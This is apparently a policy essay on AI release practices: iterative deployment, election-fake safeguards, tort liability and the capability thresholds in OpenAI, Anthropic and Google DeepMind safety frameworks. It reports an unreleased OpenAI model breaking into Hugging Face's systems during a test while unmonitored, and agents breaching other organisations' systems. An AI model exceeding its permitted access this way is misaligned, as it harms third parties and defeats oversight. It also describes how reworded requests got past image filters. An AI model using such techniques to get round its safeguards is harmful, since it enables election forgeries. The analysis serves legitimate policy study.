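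Vetted trials also exclude most people who are likely to attempt forgery. The roughly 400 early users of DALL-E 2, for example, included OpenAI employees. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board should choose who gets early access. This would bring in a wider range of uses, and outside auditors would have less reason to fear losing access if they published unflattering results. But the board would still be unlikely to seek out forgers.

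ChatGPT's first users resembled the later public because the product was open to the public from the start. But a developer usually can't make a trial representative while keeping it small.

Robert Trager, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and each differs only slightly from the last. He doubted that OpenAI's systems would always fit that pattern. OpenAI partly concedes this, calling lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones.

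### The objection from scale

If one user in 10,000 would try to fake a ballot photograph, a trial of 30,000 randomly chosen people would include about three forgers, and a launch to 100 million would include about 10,000. The developer would learn much more from the first few cases than from the ten-thousandth, but the harm would keep growing with the number of users. This is a strong reason to start small if the purpose is to learn, especially for a product like ChatGPT, which now has hundreds of millions of users.

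Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, told Nolan that OpenAI's approach was "reckless experimenting on the public". Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of OpenAI, called its policy an excuse for releasing products without first testing them properly in a closed environment.

Defenders can reply that ChatGPT was a later step, since developers had been using GPT-3 for more than two years and OpenAI had built what it learned into the new product. Some misuse also appears only at scale, because a covert influence team, for example, has little reason to join a vetted trial. A society cannot get used to a technology that only 400 people have tried. And waiting does not keep the technology out of the world when competitors are close behind, as they were with GPT-2 and DALL-E 2.

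The point about competitors is the strongest of these, though it justifies releasing something sooner rather than to everyone at once. OpenAI could have limited sign-ups for ChatGPT, as it had for DALL-E 2 months earlier, and raised the limit as its safeguards held up. The claim about adaptation is harder to assess. People do learn from early fakes, but what they learn can go out of date. For example, garbled lettering is no longer a reliable sign of an AI image.

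### OpenAI's current position

In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive restated the company's policy of iterative deployment in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). He called the fear about GPT-2 "a misplaced worry" but credited it with leading the company to this policy, "one of the most important things we've figured out". He wrote that society has to deal with each new level of capability as it comes, because "society and technology co-evolve, and that requires time". He also said that iterative deployment was not OpenAI's only safety strategy and that the company might sometimes have to give users less freedom for the sake of resilience.

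Altman promised to err on the side of caution under uncertainty and to relax constraints as evidence accumulates. DALL-E 2's release fits that description well, but ChatGPT's fits it less well because it opened to everyone on its first day.

For the most powerful future systems, OpenAI now proposes that labs provide more of the proof of safety before release. On November 30, 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that their plan would require labs to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability. The proposal would do little about election misuse, because an image generator far below such a limit can fake a ballot photograph.

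## The case that known risks called for earlier safeguards

Critics of the large developers want safeguards to come first for ordinary products such as image generators, and not only for superintelligence. They object mainly to how companies have handled risks that were already well known. Their argument has four premises:

- People had publicly predicted the misuse.
- A workable safeguard existed.
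- The developer launched without it.
- Other people bore the harm.

The critics conclude that the developer should have added the safeguard before launch or delayed the launch. Learning from use is a poor defence when the risk was already known.

### What the critics asked for

The Center for Countering Digital Hate wanted companies to work with researchers before launch to find and block jailbreaks, which are reworded requests that get past a safeguard. This need not have taken long, since the Center's own researchers had one day to learn the common techniques before trying them on the four image generators. Callum Hood, a researcher at the Center, told the BBC that companies "can introduce safeguards that work" if they have the will, according to GZERO Media's *AI election safeguards aren’t great*.

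In July 2024 the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy group in Washington, published a longer list, *Election Integrity Recommendations for Generative AI Developers* (Harper, 2024). Harper asked companies to block realistic but deceptive pictures of political events, including alleged election fraud, by checking both the request and the finished image. He also asked them to audit these filters before elections, update them as new rumours appeared, and release no tools that copy real people's voices. Finally, he wanted companies to bar political campaigns from using their AI products for the time being, because researchers knew too little about how campaigns would use them. That request goes beyond the four premises because it is based on a lack of knowledge about a risk, not on a prediction.

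In *The Shortlist*, written for the group Protect Democracy, Schneidman (2024) asked for properly staffed election teams at least six months before the US vote. Norden, of the Brennan Center, told Hendrix he wanted detection tools that could read the marks in any company's AI images. The Center's president, Michael Waldman, asked companies to write rules against misleading voters and to enforce them.

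David Evan Harris worked on election interference and responsible AI at Facebook and Meta from 2018 to 2023, and now advises the Brennan Center for Justice. In *Written Testimony of David Evan Harris* (2024), he told a US Senate subcommittee that "voluntary self-regulation is a myth" and asked for laws that make AI companies liable for their products and require provenance data that is hard to remove. The record of one voluntary accord supports his view. Technology companies signed it in Munich in early 2024, promising to protect that year's elections from deceptive AI. When the Brennan Center reviewed the results, it had to rely on the companies' own reports. By August 2026, Norden could find no recent progress reports, and the accord's website seemed to have disappeared.

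Most of these requests came after the launches that prompted them, and Harper acknowledged that the election year was already half over. The critics were often asking for safeguards before an election rather than at launch, which gives a developer with a product already on the market more time.

### Testing the premises on election fakes

Public predictions that AI would be misused in elections are easy to document. In February 2023, a video that used a fabricated voice to make the Chicago mayoral candidate Paul Vallas seem to condone police killings went viral just before the vote. Panditharatne and Giansiracusa used the case in *How AI Puts Elections at Risk and the Needed Safeguards* to warn of much more to come. *Preparing for Generative AI in the 2024 Election* describes a meeting that August, at which two universities brought together people from academia, industry and civil society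 to discuss how generative AI might affect the 2024 US election. By then, OpenAI had banned pictures of ballot boxes for a year.

It is harder to show that a workable safeguard existed. The best evidence comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate's tests, in which ChatGPT Plus and Microsoft's Image Creator blocked every compromising picture of Joe Biden or Donald Trump but let through many fake scenes of voting. The companies clearly knew how to block political images, but a filter that looks for famous names or faces may find neither in a fake voting scene. One successful request described a dumpster holding boxes of paper with filled-in circles, without mentioning ballots. ChatGPT's cartoon replies in October 2026 show that a company can handle such requests now, but they are only weak evidence that it could have done so in 2024.

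All four companies in the 2024 tests had rules against misleading content, so whether they launched without a safeguard depends partly on whether a rule counts as one. The critics reply that a rule does nothing until someone enforces it, and they are right on this point, because a usage policy alone is unlikely to stop a forger.

The harm fell on others, but its size is uncertain. Before the 2024 New Hampshire primary, robocalls in a fake Biden voice urged people not to vote. The audio reportedly cost $1 and took less than 20 minutes to make, according to the Brennan Center for Justice's *Preparing to Fight AI-Backed Voter Suppression* (2024). Voters and election offices had to deal with the result. Norden told Hendrix that around 30% of election officials report threats, abuse or harassment, and that offices now spend time and money on security that they once spent on running elections.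 He blames false conspiracy theories, which AI fakes only partly feed. He also says the change began in 2020, before the public had image generators, so AI cannot have caused most of that burden.

### How negligence law treats foreseeable harm

The critics' argument resembles a claim of negligence, the part of tort law that lets people sue someone whose carelessness injured them. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, explain that US law already requires AI developers to take reasonable care not to injure people or damage property. When a third party misuses a product, courts now tend to excuse the maker only if the misuse was unforeseeable. Published warnings and a company's own statements about misuse can therefore be used in court to show that it was foreseeable. For example, a usage policy that bans pictures of ballot boxes is good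 evidence that the company expected people to ask for them.

A developer is liable for foreseeable misuse only if the victim also shows that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. Some courts have protected gun manufacturers from liability for misuse that anyone could foresee, partly because they thought such liability would be bad for society.

The best-known test of reasonable care comes from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was away. Judge Learned Hand compared three quantities: the burden of the precaution (B), the probability of harm without it (P) and the size of the loss (L). A defendant who skips the precaution is negligent if

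B < P × L

Suppose a developer could finish a filter for fake election pictures by delaying a launch for one week. In this invented example, the delay would cost the developer $2 million, and a serious incident would cost other people $10 million. If the chance of an incident is 0.3, the expected loss is $3 million, so the developer has a duty to the public to delay. If the chance is 0.1, the expected loss is $1 million and the developer may launch. The expected loss equals the cost of the delay at a probability of 0.2.

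A critic and a developer could therefore agree on both dollar figures and still disagree about the launch, because one puts P at 0.3 and the other at 0.1. Public predictions do little to settle this disagreement. Based on them, someone will almost certainly try to fake a ballot photograph, but P is the chance that an attempt causes $10 million of harm, and that is much less likely. People who call the misuse "predictable" often mean the attempt, while developers who call the risk small often mean the serious harm.

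The example also assumes that the filter would prevent the harm entirely. If it only halved the chance of an incident, from 0.3 to 0.15, a delay costing $2 million would prevent an expected $1.5 million in harm, and the developer would not be obliged to delay. P in the formula is best read as the reduction in probability that the precaution achieves, so a less effective safeguard justifies a shorter delay.

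The critics' best answer is that starting early can reduce B, because a developer that begins building a filter when it first learns of a risk may not need to delay the launch. OpenAI banned ballot-box images in 2022 and had many months to work on enforcement before the 2024 election. If the remaining work would have cost $200,000, the developer would have been obliged to do it even at a probability of 0.03. A company that waits until launch week causes much of the cost of delay itself.

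### Hindsight

Developers can reply that any harm looks predictable once it has happened. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, and it affects the estimate of likelihood that the formula depends on. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked some people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. They told others that the city had declined and a flood had followed, and asked whether the city had been negligent. About three quarters of the people deciding in advance thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the cost. Most of those judging afterwards called the same decision negligent, and warning them about hindsight bias made no difference.

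For fake election evidence, this reply weakens claims about how likely the misuse was, but not claims about what kind of misuse to expect, because the warnings predate the harm. Harris's testimony is useful for the same reason. In September 2024, he listed dangers that he thought still lay ahead, including realistic real-time deepfakes and hundreds of thousands of independent chatbots spreading malicious views, so nobody can later accuse him of choosing them in hindsight. But none of these warnings gave a probability that a court could use as P, and it is easy to remember the warnings that came true and forget the rest.

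A developer could protect itself by writing down its own risk estimate before launch. But Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that under negligence law, a company may avoid investigating or recording a risk because the record could help a plaintiff later. They suggest that legislatures could require the records or treat them as evidence of care. Either change would also let outsiders check whether the company's estimates were any good.

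### The cost of refusing legitimate requests

A filter also has a cost that does not appear in an engineering budget. It stops satirists, journalists, teachers and people who train election workers to recognise fakes. Suppose that a service receives a million election-related image requests and that 1,000 of them are meant to deceive. A filter that blocks 90% of the deceptive requests and 2% of the legitimate ones would stop 900 fakes and refuse about 20,000 honest users, or 22 for every fake. (These figures are also invented, but deceptive requests are almost certainly a small minority, and any filter that makes mistakes will then refuse many more honest people than its error rate suggests.)

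Better filters cannot fully solve this, because the same picture can be satire in one place and deception in another, and no check on the original request can distinguish the two. In August 2023, a parody account posted an AI image of Trump at a cookout, with the word "parody" only in its profile. Other accounts shared the image without any such notice, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate found one uncorrected post with up to 369,500 views. Harper writes that companies may find it infeasible to separate deceptive realistic images from harmless ones, and may then want to ban both temporarily.

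A narrower safeguard would block fewer legitimate uses. ChatGPT restricts realism rather than subject, so it produces cartoons that a satirist can use but a forger can't. A journalist who needs a realistic example for an article about fakes would still be blocked. Harper's proposal to let users appeal would help in some of these cases, though a two-day appeal is little use to a newsroom. The objection that safeguards block legitimate uses is strong against blanket bans on political content, but much weaker against a ban on realistic scenes of ballot fraud, which few honest users need. It is also fairly strong against Harper's proposed ban on voice cloning, which would stop people from using a copy of their own voice to speak in another language.

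### Whether a rival would have done the same

A developer may also argue that its restraint would achieve nothing because a forger could use another product. When Tow Center researchers asked six generators to place fifteen public figures at a protest, they found what Columbia Journalism Review's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself You Can Too* calls a "patchwork of restrictions". Someone refused by one tool has a reasonable chance of succeeding with another, or with an open-weight model.

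In the earlier example, suppose most forgers would switch to another tool, so that a week's delay lowers the chance of an incident only from 0.3 to 0.25. The delay then saves an expected $500,000 and is no longer worth $2 million. The availability of other tools could also defeat a lawsuit, because a victim who would have suffered the same harm anyway will struggle to show that this developer caused it.

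The argument assumes that forgers who are refused by one tool will try another. A paid influence team probably will, but a partisan who wants one picture that evening may give up, and is even less likely to install an open-weight model. A company that relies on this argument should have to produce evidence that few people give up.

Every company can also make the same argument about the others, and if they all do, none adds the safeguard, even if all would prefer that everyone had it. Harris saw something similar at Facebook. In 2018 the company reduced viral videos in its feeds, TikTok took over that market, and Facebook and Instagram later brought such videos back to compete. He concludes that the law must apply to all companies at once.

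Negligence law can push companies to adopt safeguards without a new statute. Courts treat failure to follow an industry's safety practices as strong evidence of carelessness, so each company that adopts a filter makes it riskier for the others to go without. Courts also don't excuse a company because everyone else was equally careless. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand ruled against the owner of two tugs that had no working radios to receive storm warnings, although few tug owners supplied them.

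### The 2026 debate on strict liability

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, compares this to the rule that a tiger's owner must pay if it hurts anyone. Strict liability for AI companies gained support in 2026 after AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. In July, soon after an OpenAI agent breached the AI company Hugging Face, Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, argued that advanced AI should be treated like dynamite blasting, because serious risk remains however careful the operator is. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate standard for such risks.

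Under strict liability, courts would not have to estimate P. In the earlier example, a developer that expects to pay for any incident would still delay at a probability of 0.3, since the delay would cost $2 million and the expected damages are $3 million. At 0.1 it would launch, as before, but it would have to pay the victims if the incident occurred. The developer would estimate P itself, using information that no jury has, and would lose money if its estimate was too low.

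An overconfident developer would launch too early despite the threat of liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that the companies most eager to release models may be those that judge their own models safest, even if that judgment is irrational. The threat also stops deterring a company once the damage exceeds what it and its insurer can pay. An article in Noema proposes punitive damages for smaller incidents that could easily have become catastrophes, so that the company pays for the risk it took while it still has the money.

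Developers also capture only part of the benefit of their products, so making them pay for all the harm could discourage releases that are good for the public overall. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* warns that tort liability of any kind could end two decades of growth led by software. Kahn adds that strict liability might reduce open-source development and might lead AI companies to enter their customers' markets, presumably because a company that must pay for its customers' mistakes would rather do the work itself.

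Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts usually refuse to hold makers strictly liable for dangerous objects that have left their possession. A company that released an open-weight model might therefore escape strict liability, while one that kept its model on its own servers, where it could still fix problems, would remain exposed. A legislature would have to write a liability rule differently to avoid rewarding the less controllable release.

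Courts may not apply the doctrine to AI. It traditionally covers uncommon activities that threaten physical injury or property damage. Deven Desai, a professor of business law, argues in Factkeepers' *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) that AI programs probably count as abnormally dangerous. He thinks the case is strongest for experimental systems that escape a company's control and that most people cannot use. An image generator with millions of users is hard to describe as uncommon. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, also favours liability but thinks the law needs three changes first.

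In *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, Marcus (2026) argues that companies should pay for the damage they cause, but rejects the view of some supporters of liability that it is a reason not to regulate. Election misuse is a good example. To recover damages, a person who stayed home because of a forged picture would have to discover that it came from an AI tool, identify the product and put a price on a lost vote, and a final judgment might take years. Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that tort law handles election interference badly and that regulation is more promising, since it can require precautions without waiting for an injured person to sue.

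## The case for tying safeguards to measured capabilities

Regulation can require precautions before a product hurts anyone, but someone still has to decide which models need which precautions. Several large developers try to decide this in advance and in writing. They name a dangerous ability, set a level of it, called a capability threshold, at which releasing a model without protection would be too risky, and promise stronger safeguards for any model that reaches that level.

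Capability thresholds partly avoid the dispute between critics and developers over how likely a launch is to cause serious harm. A laboratory can test whether a model helps a novice with a task that used to need an expert, but nobody can say with much confidence whether a launch has a 10% or a 30% chance of causing serious harm. Thresholds also let developers release weak models quickly, because only dangerous ones have to wait.

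### How a threshold works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) starts from a threat model of how someone could cause severe harm and what ability they currently lack. In biology, a model reaches the High threshold if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it meaningfully helps a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical, the next threshold, if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can do all the work itself once someone connects it to the right equipment.

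OpenAI then tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, to learn what an attacker could get out of it if the safeguards failed. Staff set pass marks for the automated tests beforehand. If a model reaches them, experts may follow up with slower work such as red-teaming or laboratory studies. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, decides whether the model has crossed the threshold and whether the planned safeguards are good enough. The company's leadership can reject the group's advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

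A test can show that a model has an ability much more easily than it can show that the model lacks one. Attackers may find better methods than the testers did, so OpenAI treats every result as a lower bound. Suppose c is the ability that the tests measured, T is the threshold, and m is a margin for whatever the tests missed. Safeguards are then due when

c + m ≥ T

When developers say they "cannot rule out" that a model has reached a threshold, they mean that its measured capability falls within a safety margin below that threshold. A larger margin delays more harmless models but lets fewer dangerous ones through. The frameworks leave the size of the margin to developers' judgment.

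### The three frameworks compared

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "alert thresholds" below each critical capability level, so that staff get a warning before a model reaches it. If a model does reach a critical level, its developers must write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal body must approve the safety case before release.

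Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has changed the most. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8 and was the fifth that year. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals' actions from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 2 (April 2025) | 3.4 (July 2026) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
| Dangers with thresholds | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research and loss of control |
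| What a model needs once it crosses one | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe harm before release, and during development at the Critical level | The protections in Anthropic's own plan; stricter ones are recommendations to the industry | A finding that the remaining risk is acceptable, with a safety case at critical levels |
| Who judges | Internal advisory group, then leadership | Anthropic, which aims to have outsiders review its published risk reports | Internal governance body |
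| Election manipulation | Usage rules and monitoring | Usage policy | Exploratory threshold |

OpenAI was still applying its 2025 version when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, although it had announced a rewrite.

### Two precautions in biology

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections than any of its earlier models had. Its policy required these protections, called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain or make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had ruled out this capability in every previous model. It said it could no longer do so for Opus 4, though it had not established that the model had the capability.

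Part of the evidence came from a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants with only ordinary internet resources scored 25% on average, while those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. The groups were small, and a good plan is only an early step toward a weapon, so the trial could not show that the model was dangerous, but the results made that hard to rule out. Anthropic released a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the same day with only the ordinary protections.

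ASL-3 includes classifiers that screen for dangerous requests and answers, exemptions for trusted users who need them, payments to outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and security measures against theft of the model's weights. All of these were in place on launch day, so the safeguard delay was zero if the measures worked.

OpenAI took a similar approach that summer. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company outlined stronger safeguards and wider testing in June 2025, as its models neared the High threshold for biology. In July it released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. OpenAI treated the agent as having reached the threshold, though it acknowledged having no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. By December it was extending the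 same caution to other dangers. Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI* that the company was assuming new models could pose a "high" risk and was strengthening their safeguards.

In both biology cases, the developer acted without waiting for proof of the risk or for an incident. Acting early was easier there than it would be for election images, because few people other than biologists have a legitimate need for what the filters block, and a company can vet biologists. It's impossible to say whether either precaution prevented an attack.

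### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to offer Claude Mythos Preview to the public. In testing, the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One of them, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Anthropic gave access to a group of technology companies and organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix such flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

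This evidence was much stronger than the evidence about Opus 4, because software maintainers can check whether a reported flaw is real, while a score on a written plan is weak evidence of what would happen in a laboratory.

However, Anthropic said that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the decision, and the July version of the policy still sets no threshold for cyberattacks. So the case supports measuring what a model can do before releasing it, but it's weak support for fixing the thresholds in advance. Anthropic made a judgment after seeing what the model could do, and a company that was less cautious or needed revenue more could have launched the model after seeing the same results.

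### GPT-6 Astra

Under OpenAI's thresholds for cyberattacks, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. On August 7, 2026, after several days of tests, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, met the Critical threshold.

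OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence that led the company to conclude on September 1 that Astra was Critical, the first of its models to reach that level. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also discovered and used two unreported flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

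OpenAI released Astra two days later, 27 days after the first warning. In that time it delayed parts of the model's development and strengthened its safeguards. On a set of jailbreak tests for cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would still have about an even chance of getting through within eight tries. OpenAI therefore added classifiers and monitoring, and made the model more cautious with accounts it considers risky. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI also monitors Astra's own conduct whenever the model uses tools, at "significant compute cost".

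At first, OpenAI let only a small group of testers use Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, reported that OpenAI admitted the limits would also block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own systems. The safeguards could even interrupt tasks unrelated to security.

Astra is the best evidence that a written threshold can slow a commercially important product. Without the Critical level, OpenAI could still have delayed the launch, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but outsiders would have had no published definition to compare with the test results.

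### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

This system once covered election manipulation. OpenAI (2023) tracked four categories in the first version of its framework, introduced that December: persuasion, cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. It rated models from low to critical in each category and would release a model only if every rating was medium or below with safeguards in place. A model would be rated critical for persuasion if its content could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. In 2024 OpenAI rated GPT-4o medium for persuasion, which allowed its release.

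On April 15, 2025, OpenAI removed the persuasion category. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said the company would instead address persuasion through its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, through restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning, and through its investigations of misuse, including influence operations.

OpenAI gave two main reasons. First, it now reserved the framework for "severe harm", which it defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, and persuasion did not fit that definition. Second, it believed that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, and pointed to its work on a shared standard for provenance data and its support for state laws on the subject.

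The new framework tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria. Applying them to the fake ballot photograph shows how far outside the framework it falls:

- **Plausible:** there must be an identifiable route from the ability to severe harm. One can imagine a forged picture setting off deadly riots, but it would need a great deal of help from events.
- **Measurable:** tests must be able to track the ability. They can, since outside groups have repeatedly measured how often image tools produce election fakes.
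- **Severe:** the harm must reach the levels above. In the earlier example, a serious election incident cost $10 million. It would take 20,000 of them to cause $200 billion of damage.
- **Net new:** the harm must have been out of reach with the tools of 2021, at that scale or cost. A skilled person could already forge such a picture then, but not in seconds and almost for free.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people must feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to repair it. A fake that circulates the night before a vote probably qualifies.

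The photograph clearly fails on severity, and that is enough to exclude it.

### The dispute over the change

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the reasoning "entirely unpersuasive". He accepted that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion, but not with a model that could talk almost anyone into almost anything. No society could cope with that, he argued, even if it had warning. He also asked o3, one of OpenAI's own models, to evaluate the argument. It called the case "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and recommended bringing persuasion back, at least as a subject of research. (A chatbot's opinion of its maker's policy is not much evidence of anything, but OpenAI did have such a list, for dangers it was studying but not yet tracking, and left persuasion off it.)

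His more general objection in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* is that a developer has to track risks "long before they become problems", because that is the purpose of such a framework. If OpenAI stops measuring persuasion because today's models fall well short of the danger level, it may not notice when a later model comes close.

A framework that covers every danger tends to apply the same checklist to all of them, and OpenAI wanted the few that could kill thousands of people to get proportionate attention. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on LessWrong, describes the new version as more sensibly structured and clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together, but expresses doubt that it commits OpenAI to much. Supporters of a narrow framework can also argue that persuasion never fitted the old one well. Experts can describe roughly what a novice would need to make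 a weapon, but there is no obvious point at which a better argument becomes dangerous. Even thezvi agreed that work on the medium level of persuasion belonged elsewhere in the company and in society.

The two sides are partly discussing different things. The objection about timing is strong for a future model with extraordinary powers of persuasion, and measuring that ability would be a small burden for OpenAI compared with being surprised by it. The objection is much weaker for the misuse people see now. The old category would not have held back an image generator that could fake a ballot photograph, because such a picture fools only some people, far short of "almost anyone". The usage policy and monitoring were the safeguards against that kind of misuse both before and after April 2025.

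They do it imperfectly. Monitoring can be ready on launch day, but it would probably miss a partisan who wants only one picture.

### Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation

Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind (2025) added a critical capability level for "harmful manipulation". A model reaches this level if, over the course of its interactions with people, it can systematically and substantially change their beliefs and behaviour in important situations, and so could reasonably be expected to add to harm on a severe scale.

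In Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), a Google representative pointed to new evaluations that included human participants. Google DeepMind (2026) later explained that researchers record participants' views on a subject, then randomly assign them to a version without AI, a model that isn't explicitly instructed to steer them, or a model that is. Afterwards, the researchers measure whether participants' attitudes and behaviour have changed. This partly answers OpenAI's objection by showing that a company can at least try to measure a model's ability to steer people.

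Google DeepMind labels the threshold exploratory and warns that it may change substantially. The company shares some of OpenAI's reasoning. It recommends only moderate security for models that reach the threshold, because the harm would develop relatively slowly and society has ways to defend itself. In April 2026 the company added lower thresholds for significant but not severe harms. These cover weapons and AI systems that might evade human control, but not manipulation.

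The threshold would not cover the fake photograph either, because it concerns people who interact with the model, such as a voter who spends an hour with a chatbot that argues against voting. People deceived by a forged picture never use the image generator. OpenAI and Google DeepMind disagree about whether to track manipulation, but neither has a capability threshold that would delay the release of an image tool because it makes convincing election fakes.

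### What thresholds leave out

This gap exists because a threshold works best for an ability that models don't yet have, so that the developer can prepare safeguards before it arrives. Image generators could already draw a plausible person beside a plausible box before most developers had a framework, so a threshold for that ability would have been out of date from the start.

Developers also prioritize severe harms because a mistake about them could be irreversible on a huge scale. This is a sensible way to allocate expert testers, but it means that a harm can be frequent, foreseeable and large in total without triggering a safeguard. The frameworks cover single routes to catastrophe, not the sum of thousands of smaller injuries. Sexual deepfakes are the clearest example. Each one can do lasting damage to a person, but no plausible number of them would meet OpenAI's definition of severe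 harm.

A developer could set a threshold for how well a safeguard works rather than for what the model can do. For instance, it could commit not to launch an image generator that produces realistic election-fraud scenes in response to more than 1% of test requests chosen by outsiders. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's 2024 figure of 41% would have far exceeded that limit. Such a limit would not require evidence that fake photographs can cause a catastrophe. It would have the weaknesses of any fixed test, including that attackers adapt, but tests for dangerous capabilities have the same weaknesses.

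### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

A capability threshold constrains a developer only as long as the developer keeps its promise to act on it. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had promised since September 2023 to pause the development and deployment of its models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of danger. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the models advanced faster than the safety procedures. Version 3.0, published on February 24, 2026, no longer contained that promise (Anthropic, 2026).

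Anthropic's main reason was that the danger depends on what every developer does. It argued that if it paused while others went ahead with weaker safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. In a statement quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

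Suppose, as a simplification, that five developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. If one developer pauses and the risk from each of the others stays the same, the figure falls to about 7.8%, so the pause helps even if nobody joins it. The pause stops helping if it raises the risk from each of the other four to about 2.5%, for example because they hurry to take the paused developer's customers or lose the benefit of its research. Anthropic's case therefore depends on a claim about how rivals would behave, and the company gave reasons for that claim but no estimate.

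*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely concluded that it had broken its commitments. Some also argued that nobody should rely on any AI company's safety promises. Thezvi thought the *Wall Street Journal*'s account, that Anthropic had retreated under competitive pressure, left a lot out but was not wrong.

The change left Anthropic's existing safeguards in place. In the July version of the policy, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, whatever other companies do. It also promises to publish regular risk reports and a list of safety goals, and to grade its own progress toward those goals, though it calls them "not hard commitments". It will follow some of its stricter recommendations if it is confident that its competitors are doing the same. But the change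 removed the unconditional promise to stop, which would have hurt the company most and which made the policy more than a description of what Anthropic already intended to do.

### Companies that set their own limits

OpenAI's framework came under similar pressure in August 2026. The 2025 version required the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards, and OpenAI had expected to update the document before any model reached that level. But it had not done so when Astra showed the first signs of Critical ability. OpenAI paused the work that did not meet its new security requirements and continued some smaller-scale training under stricter controls. The company could argue that this respected the purpose of the rule, but a strict reader could answer that it was writing the standard while already developing the model that had to meet it.

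On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company needed an approach that "extends beyond" its existing framework. The reason was that checks before release can come too late. In July, an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test, which no safeguard tied to a launch could have prevented. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because, by its chief scientist's account, the company had underestimated what the model could do. In the terms used above, OpenAI's margin m was too small. OpenAI now monitors all such tests of its most capable models, which takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models themselves.

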